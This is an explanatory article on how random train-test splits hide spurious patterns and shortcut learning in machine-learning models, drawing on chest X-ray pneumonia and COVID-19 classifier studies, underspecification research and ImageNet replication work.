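# Spurious patterns and distribution shift: when people can spot errors that a random train-test split hides

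## What a random train-test split measures

A machine-learning model learns patterns from a collection of examples, and some of those patterns hold only in that collection. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

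The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Much of the 0.931 has little to do with lungs. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets 0.861 on the same test. Ranking by hospital doesn't help within a single hospital system, and there the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Zech and colleagues also trained a network to tell the two hospital systems apart, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each.

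The researchers had tested the network on patients who were not in its training data, which is the standard textbook test. That test guarantees quite a lot, but people disagree about what else to do, and in particular about whether a person who looks at the patterns a model has learned can pick out the ones that will fail.

### The guarantee

Training means adjusting a model until its outputs match the known answers, or labels, on a set of examples. High accuracy on those examples means little, since a model could memorise them, so developers score the model on a test set held out from training. In a random split, they divide one dataset into training and test sets at random. *Splytters* (2026), which describes a software library for building other kinds of split, calls this the default protocol in the field. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*,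 scoring on unseen data became a norm in the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA wanted a way to check whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress.

A distribution here is how often each combination of input and label occurs. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source, in the same way, as the training data, and out-of-distribution if their source differs in some respect. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data people use it on. These terms need a reference point, which is the population the original data represent. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers blame "out-of-distribution" data for almost any failure without defining that population, and that nearly every example counts as out-of-distribution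 if the term is read loosely enough.

The held-out score is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on in-distribution data, meaning that its average across many possible test sets equals the true accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for a test score to measure this accuracy well: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

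A test set can easily lose its independence from the model. A developer who tries twenty models on one test set and keeps the best has used the test set to choose the model, so the model's score will overstate how well it performs. If each score has a 5% chance of being misleading and the errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty is misleading. In practice, reusing a test set seems to do less harm than this calculation suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants repeatedly check their progress against the same held-out data, and found little evidence of harm from the reuse.

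How precise is the estimate? For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent test examples, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 95% of 1,000 test examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 1000} \approx 0.0069$, or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

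The simple formula makes the error bar too small when test examples come in related groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recalculated the error bar for a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and found it was three times as large as the simple formula gives. Several X-rays of one patient cause the same problem. But the correction changes only the error bar, and statisticians know how to make it.

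The error bar on a test score does not account for a change in the source of the data. For example, a model might be trained to tell cows from camels on photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. If it looks only at the ground, it will score about 95% on a random split, with a standard error of 0.7 points on 1,000 test photographs. In a place where both animals are as often on grass as on sand, the same model will score 50%. The 95% score was correct and precise, but it applies only to photographs with the original mix of animals and backgrounds.

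Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, studied a popular public collection of children's chest X-rays that has its own official test set. They trained a simple model on file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, with no access to the pictures themselves. They first tested it by cross-validation within the training images, which means dividing the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been tested. The model distinguished pneumonia from healthy lungs with a balanced accuracy of 0.992. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes, so guessing gets 0.5. On the official test set, the same model got 0.496. With about 5,000 training images, the sampling error on the 0.992 would be around a tenth of a percentage point if the images were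 independent.

This result shows that pooling all the images and splitting them at random, as some published studies of this collection have done, can raise a model's test score for using information unrelated to pneumonia. Vangala and colleagues note that it does not prove that any particular neural network uses the file properties or their traces in the image.

### Which shifts do the damage

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label. The usual classification has three kinds of distribution shift:

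- In covariate shift the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while the label that goes with a given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that trains on daytime images and then has to work at night.
- In label shift the frequency of the labels $p(y)$ changes, while examples of each label look as they did before. A pneumonia model that moves from Mount Sinai, where a third of the X-rays are positive, to the NIH, where about one in eighty is, meets a label shift (and probably other shifts as well).
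- In concept shift the link $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so that the same input now calls for a different label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so that a translation system may need different outputs for the same input in different places.

The cow-and-camel model fails only when the link between the ground and the animal changes. If camels become nine times as common as cows, the model still gets 95%, as long as 95% of camels are still photographed on sand and 95% of cows on grass. It also gets 95% if most photographs come from sandy places, as long as 95% of the animals on sand are still camels and 95% of those on grass are still cows. If the link between ground and animal disappears, the model is guessing, and if the link reverses, the model is wrong nearly every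 time.

The textbook categories get a little slippery here. A photograph of a cow on sand is a photograph of a cow everywhere, so for the whole image $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed at all, and one could file the case under covariate shift: cows on sand used to be rare and now they are common. What changes is the link between the label and one part of the image. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, write this down by dividing the input into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$:

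$$p_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y)$$

Here "test" means the new data, not the held-out part of a random split. Cows have the same shape in the training and test data, but the share standing on grass drops from 95% in training to 50% in test.

The pneumonia study shows how such a link can arise by accident. A larger share of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, so pooling them with the other hospital system's X-rays made the hospital a predictor of the diagnosis, though neither system's data contained that link alone. The researchers then tested this by drawing new training sets with pneumonia rates they chose. When the two systems had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When the rates differed tenfold, the internal score went up, but the improvement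 did not carry over to Indiana.

A drop in accuracy on new data is not enough to identify which shift caused it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a sepsis-warning model used at hundreds of American hospitals. When outsiders tested it at a large academic centre, it had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The poor performance might come from a broken link between some feature and the label, from different patients, or from a model that was never very good.

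### Spurious for what?

A spurious pattern is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not in the data people will use the model on. That feature is called the cue, such as the grass, the hospital or the file size. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue instead of the feature the task is about. Models readily learn shortcuts, often because cues are easier to learn.

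This definition makes "spurious" relative to a use. Some researchers prefer a causal definition. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) treats an attribute as spurious if it correlates with the label in training but is causally irrelevant to it, such as snow behind an animal or hospital tags on X-rays. The two definitions agree in most cases, but they differ when a non-causal link is stable. If a model only ever ranked X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and both kept their present mix of patients, the hospital would continue to predict pneumonia and a model that used it would continue to score well. The model would still be a poor tool for a doctor at either hospital, who needs to tell that hospital's patients apart. The same pattern becomes an error when the model is used on X-rays from Indiana.

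So it is impossible to tell from the dataset alone which patterns are spurious. Someone has to know, or find out, something about where the model will be used. This is the main reason to think that people might provide information that a test score doesn't.

Overfitting also makes a model look better than it is, but it needs a different remedy from spurious patterns. An overfitted model fits the training examples more closely than the distribution they came from. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe the underlying problem in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*: any sample has chance idiosyncrasies that disappear when one draws a new sample from the same process. A spurious pattern belongs to the process itself, so it will also appear in a new sample and in the held-out part of the original one. A random split therefore catches overfitting but misses spurious patterns.

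Leakage occurs when information from the test data enters training. *AI-driven healthcare* lists the common causes as a faulty split, processing the whole dataset before dividing it, or having the same patient on both sides. With leakage, the score overestimates performance even on new data from the same source. A cleaner split fixes leakage but does not remove a spurious pattern. To separate the two problems, Vangala and colleagues searched for near-duplicates between the training images and the official test set, and found none at their main similarity threshold. A separate model could still distinguish images from the two sets with an AUC of 0.697, or 0.898 when the lungs were healthy. The sets therefore differed, but the reason is not clear from the published records.

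Each problem, when it occurs alone, leaves its own trace in the accuracy figures:

| Problem | Training examples | Held-out part of a random split | Fresh examples, same source | Examples from the intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | high | low | low | low |
| Leakage | high | high | low | low |
| Spurious pattern | high | high | high | low |

### Two ways to see what a model has learned

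A developer who has no data from the intended use cannot fill in the last column of that table. They can instead look at the patterns themselves, in two ways.

A readable model is one whose learned rules or curves a person can inspect directly. An extreme example is the one-line rule that ranks pneumonia cases by hospital. Anyone who reads it can see that it uses no information about the lungs, whatever its AUC.

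Most neural networks are not like this, so people rely on post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an opaque model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. One common form is the heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Zech and colleagues used heatmaps of their hospital-detecting network to illustrate the influence of the small markers that label the left or right side of the body.

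Another form is a simple model that imitates the opaque one. Elangovan and colleagues did this with a language model that searches biomedical abstracts for statements that one protein modifies another in a particular way. Its precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) was 62.5% on a random-split test set, but when experts checked 30 of its confident predictions on new abstracts, only 6 were correct. The researchers trained a decision tree of at most four levels to reproduce the language model's predictions from surface patterns, such as how close together the protein names and certain trigger words were. The tree's agreement with the language model was 0.73 on the test set and 0.85 on confident predictions about new abstracts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is decent evidence that the language model relied on word distance, though the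 tree could only use patterns that the researchers had thought to give it.

The figure of 0.73 also illustrates the main difference between the two approaches. A readable model makes its predictions using the rules people read, while a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and may match it well or badly. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* warns that post hoc methods often give plausible but misleading accounts. Readers of such an explanation therefore have to judge whether it describes the model accurately, as well as whether the pattern will hold where the model will be used.

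## Why models learn shortcuts and random splits reward them

Knowing why a model learned a pattern makes it easier to judge whether the pattern will hold on new data. Sometimes the model learned a shortcut because it was the most accurate rule available for the data the developers collected.

### When the cue is the better predictor

Take the cows and camels again, in equal numbers. The ground matches the animal in 95% of the collected photographs. The animal's shape is the feature the task is about, but some animals are far away or half hidden, so the model gets the right animal from the shape in only 90% of photographs. Suppose also that the two err independently given the label, so that a cow on sand is no harder to recognise by its shape than a cow on grass. That gives four cases:

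| Ground points to | Shape points to | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| right animal | right animal | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 |
| right animal | wrong animal | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| wrong animal | right animal | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
| wrong animal | wrong animal | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 |

The ground and the shape indicate different labels in 14% of photographs, and in those the ground indicates the correct label about twice as often. The most accurate predictor therefore always chooses the label the ground indicates, and it scores 95%. The shape affects only how confident the model should be, which is 99.4% when the two indicate the same label and 68% when they don't.

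On 1,000 random test photographs, the ground rule gets about 950 right and misses the 50 or so where the ground suggests the wrong animal. A shape rule would get about 45 of those 50 right but only 900 overall, so a developer who compared the two would pick the ground rule. Its lead of 50 photographs is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

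In a place where the ground matches the animal half the time, the ground rule scores 50% and the shape rule still scores 90%. If the ground matches the animal in a share $q$ of the new photographs, the ground rule scores $q$, so it beats the shape rule only when $q$ is above 0.9. The developer cannot estimate $q$ from the collected photographs. With a hundred times as many from the same source, the developer would estimate the 95% more precisely and become more confident in the ground rule. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* similarly notes that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning in medical imaging.

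*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of case a structural failure. The most accurate model for the collected data has to use the cue, so better training on the same data can't fix the problem. One of its examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show, so the ink carried real information. But when a clinic uses the network to help make the diagnosis, the lesions won't have been marked yet.

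The arithmetic depends on the shape being the weaker feature. If the model read the shape correctly 97% of the time, the best rule would follow the shape. Two features that are each weaker than the ground can also outweigh it together. If the model could read the head and the body separately, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, then when both indicated a different label from the ground, the odds would be 81 to 19 that they were right. A model that followed them in those cases would be about 98% accurate.

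### Features that are easy to learn

In many image tasks, the object alone is enough to determine the answer, yet networks often rely on the background. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied why in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data in which they controlled how reliable and how simple each feature was.

They measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs. In their simple feature, one class has positive values and the other negative values, so one cut separates them. In the complex features, the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, which takes six cuts. They made the simple feature noisy, so it was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. Small networks trained on only the complex features reached 100% test accuracy. Adding the noisy simple feature lowered it to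 about 95%. When they then randomised the simple feature in the test data, accuracy fell to 50%, which showed that the networks had learned nothing usable from the complex features.

A random split doesn't reward the shortcut in this experiment, because a network that used a complex feature would score 100%. But training on all the features together never produced such a network, even after a search over four training settings. A developer who sees 95% can't tell from the score that 100% was possible.

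The same researchers also made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, where the digit and the photograph both identified the class. Four standard image networks used only the digit. They scored 100%, so a random split would not show that they ignored the photographs. Randomising the photographs did not change the score, although one of the networks could get 95.4% from the photographs alone.

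*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) also found that an easy, weakly predictive feature can suppress a harder, more predictive one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) then distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each helped predict the label. When the circle was much larger, the network relied on it too heavily, even if the square was more predictive. This may partly explain why backgrounds matter so much, since they usually fill more of the picture than the animal does.

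Hermann and colleagues found almost none of this bias in linear models, which add up weighted features. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. This is a limited point in favour of readable models, many of which are linear. A linear model would still follow the ground in the 95%/90% example, because the ground is the better predictor there.

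*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when a network learns an easy and a hard feature together, the easy one accounts for much more of the variation in the network's internal activity. The researchers attribute this gap partly to networks learning hard features later and partly to there being more ways to represent hard features. The gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first and the researchers counted all the input patterns that made up that feature.

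Predictivity and availability are partly linked. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability directly and found that it rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label. A cue that predicts the label well is therefore also easier for the network to pick up. However, when there are several shortcuts, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than the others. This matters in Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the bird's habitat. A large majority of the birds are land birds, and that imbalance became a second shortcut.

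Barsbey and colleagues found that a larger learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) made networks less reliant on spurious features. They saw this with artificial data and with natural photographs, where they measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. They attribute part of the effect to the confident mistakes that networks make, when the learning rate is large, on examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the label. Networks' tendency to learn easy features is strong, but it depends partly on training settings that developers may choose for other reasons.

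### When the proper feature is always right

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a model can learn a shortcut even when the proper feature always predicts the right answer and is easy to learn. In their tasks, that feature is shape, which a linear model can use alone to separate the classes, while the shortcut cue is right only some of the time. They identified two mechanisms, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

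Geometric skew concerns the size of a linear model's weights. The model's margin on an example is how far its output lies on the correct side of zero. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the model needs larger weights to reach a margin of at least 1 on every training example when there are more examples. They suspect, but do not prove, that this is because larger training sets contain more rare and difficult cases.

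In the cow-and-camel photographs, a model that uses only shape needs weights large enough to classify all the animals. If it also puts some weight on the ground, the ground contributes much of what is needed to classify most of the animals, and the shape weights need only be large enough for the few on unusual ground. The total weight is smaller, so the model with the smallest weights uses the ground, even though shape alone would have been enough.

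Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for the whole collection. For a cue with values +1 and −1, the weight $w$ on the cue satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r = 0.04$, the weight $w$ on the cue is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then reduces the margin of a majority example by $2w$, which is at least 1.2, so an example whose margin was 1 is misclassified. If the cue has no link to the label, the "minority" is half the collection, $r$ is close to 1, and the upper bound on $w$ is close to 0.

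Statistical skew has to do with how long the model is trained. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. At the start, all examples have about the same influence, and the average step changes the cue's weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. For $p = 0.95$ this is 0.9, compared with 1 for a shape feature of the same scale that always agrees with the label. So early in training, the model puts nearly as much weight on the cue as on the shape.

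Later steps can reverse this, but their corrections are small because the error is small by then. Without geometric skew, the ratio of the cue's contribution to the shape's shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving this ratio requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Developers stop training long before the cue's influence is gone.

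The two skews usually occur together, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical skew. They made two copies of each image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed, so the cue did not predict the label overall. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new cases to separate, so they create no geometric skew. Neural networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

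Some shortcuts would be hard to find by inspecting the data. In another of their experiments, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one. Tint did not correlate with animal, so a person who checked whether cats were bluer than dogs would have found no difference. Yet when all the test photographs were greenish, accuracy fell by about 20% or more. The researchers traced the drop to a link between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

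The proofs apply to linear models on deliberately easy tasks, where a model trained on data with neither skew does not rely on the cue. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on real data to fail in other ways too.

### Equally accurate models that differ on new data

If the shape always indicates the correct label, a model that uses only the shape and one that uses both the shape and the ground can get almost the same score on a random split, so the score gives a developer no reason to choose one over the other. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure could return many different models with equally good held-out scores, and arbitrary details determine which one it returns.

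They illustrate it with a simple epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. With the first pair, the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and with the second, about 1.5%.

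D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. Their accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images was at most weakly correlated with accuracy on the pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the best test score would not have improved accuracy on pixelated images much.

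The copies failed in different ways, which is the evidence for underspecification. If the data had determined which cue the models used, the copies should all have failed in about the same way.

These classifiers are old and small by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger one that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. Its average accuracy was higher on every test, reaching 86.2% on the ordinary test set, but the copies still differed on images with reduced contrast. Their accuracy on those images had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary images.

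The same happened in more practical settings. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers also used BERT, a language model from 2018, to make 100 versions of a system that rates how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the test set. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men, and compared this with the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

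Underspecification also affects models that people can read. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants occur together, so the models could use different variants and do about equally well on British test data. How well a model did on British data was only weakly related to how well it did on the "non-British" group, with a rank correlation of 0.135. A person could see which variants each model used, but would probably need to know which variants affect eye pressure to guess which models would work elsewhere.

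When a shortcut comes from a structural failure, removing it lowers the score on the random split. In the 95%/90% example, a model that ignores the ground scores five points lower, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to use it. When the shortcut comes from underspecification, a model without it can score just as well. The developer only needs other information to identify that model, such as a different test or the judgment of someone who reads the models' patterns.

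### Making a cue stronger on purpose

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used street images of trucks and buses, both of which are often white, to build training and test sets with a controlled link between colour and vehicle type. As the share of white trucks rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on test data with the same colour bias, but the model's score for detecting trucks fell by 21% on the original test data.

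A developer who looked only at the biased test data would have seen a steady improvement, but the loss on the original data was about five times the gain on the biased data. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to motivate their own method for reducing shortcuts, and they describe it as a source of clues rather than a full measurement. Still, the direction of the result fits the arithmetic above, which predicts that a model gains more on biased data by following a cue when that cue is more reliable.

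Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, inserted a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech, leaving the angry, sad and neutral recordings unchanged. A model trained on the original recordings had an AUC of 0.761 for "happy". With the coughs, the AUC rose to 0.943.

The test recordings came from a separate session rather than a random split, but this didn't help because the researchers had put coughs in that session too. Holding out a different speaker, session or hospital exposes a cue only if the cue changes as well. The result shows how much a useless cue can raise a model's test score, but not how badly the cough-trained model would do on ordinary speech. The model also used the cue imperfectly, since a flawless cough detector would have scored close to 1.

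### Chest X-rays

In hospitals, nobody adds the cue on purpose. Zech and colleagues' experiment varying pneumonia rates comes closest to the truck study, because it used real X-rays and changed only how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Each version of the dataset had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
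|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With the most unequal rates, ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, slightly more than the network got from the images when the rates were equal. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are much less certain than the internal ones. The confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, so the network may not have become worse on the Indiana X-rays, but it is clearer that the internal gains did not carry over to them.

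Removing the cue from the images would be hard, because covering the marker in the corner would leave plenty of other evidence. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough for a network to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

Training on one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, so air looked white. The inversion is easy to see, but the researchers noticed it only when they went through the images by hand.

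COVID-19 X-ray classifiers are a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the approach of several published systems that appeared to detect the disease very accurately. Their positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and their negative ones came from the NIH. No source supplied both positive and negative images, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

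DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations and found the same problem in simpler models and in models tested with stricter labels, under which a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. When they edited the images to swap the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose about a millionfold. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only a handful had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds. These edits are stronger evidence than a heatmap because they show that changing the cue changes the prediction.

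Collecting both classes from one region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain also did well on internal data and poorly on outside data. The positive and negative images still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

Even a test at another hospital may not expose a model's reliance on some cues. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front, in both their own data and the outside data. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in both. A model can use such a feature and still pass the outside test if the feature is linked to the diagnosis in both places. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

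Later work on COVID-19 X-rays is mixed. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a model whose AUC fell from 0.76 on its original data to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, though the drop need not come from a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks built to detect specific cues. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That suggests careful collection helps, at least with those two cues. One of the three collections, BIMCV, has the same name as the source of the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Valencia data. When the negative images in that data came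 from elsewhere, networks still exploited a difference between the two groups.

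## The view that ordinary test accuracy is a good enough guide

Defenders of ordinary test accuracy argue that it is usually a good way to choose a model. They say most real datasets are unlike the cow-and-camel example, where the model that scores best on a random split is the one that fails in the new place. When researchers score many models on both the usual test set and shifted data, the two accuracies usually rise together, so the model with the best ordinary score tends to be at or near the top on the shifted data too. On this view, shortcuts may lower every model's accuracy on new data, but a developer who has to pick one model should still pick the one with the best ordinary score.

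### A second test set for ImageNet

The first major evidence for this view comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Researchers had been ranking models on the original test sets for almost a decade and might have tuned their models to those particular images. For the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the original, and paid crowd workers to pick the ones that matched each label.

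Every model did worse on the new images. The drop was 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, and the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet the new accuracy followed a straight line:

$$acc_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot acc_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

A model with 80% accuracy on the original images gets about 69% on the new ones, and a model with 70% gets about 58%. Each point gained on the old test set therefore came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. If developers had only been fitting their models to the old test images, the later gains should have been smaller on the new images.

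The drop probably came from small differences in how people chose the images. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as a match for its label. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set for the images workers picked most often, but 11.8 points lower for images they picked about as often as the original ones. The labels were correct in both versions, and in both, the models' accuracies had a roughly linear relationship with their accuracies on the original test set. The ranking of the models was therefore stable, but their average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the two versions because of a detail of data collection that few users would think to ask about.

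Later replications also found large drops in accuracy and stable rankings, according to a review by Freiesleben and Zezulka. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, by Shirali and Hardt, describes a version of ImageNet whose images are selected by their captions alone. Models trained on the original do significantly worse on it. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. They retrained the main model designs of the past decade on it, and the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. This is good evidence that a design that beats another on one dataset will also beat it on a different dataset when both are retrained on it. It doesn't show whether an already trained model will work on a hospital's patients, since the hospital won't be retraining it.

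### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 models to test whether the pattern holds beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained many models on one dataset, varying the design, settings and amount of data, and scored each on an in-distribution test set and a shifted one. They then plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy and fitted a line.

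The axes use a probit scale, which stretches them near 100% because a point of accuracy is harder to gain there than near 50%. The probit, written $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. The points lie closer to a straight line on this scale than on a plain percentage scale.

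The fit is often very tight. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
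| Wildlife photographs | cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

When Miller and colleagues varied the settings, the training time or the amount of training data, models moved along the line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. They conclude that if the line holds for the shifts a developer expects, the developer can choose the best model for shifted data by choosing the best one on the ordinary test set.

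Why would there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model as an illustration. Suppose every image has a difficulty $\tau$, every classifier has a single skill level $s$, and the classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

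On the probit scale, accuracy is a straight line in $s$ for any test set, so the accuracies on two test sets also form a straight line when plotted against each other. For example, suppose $\sigma = 1$ in both sets and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. Every classifier then loses about 0.35 on the probit scale, so one with 84% accuracy drops to 74% and one with 97.7% drops to 95%.

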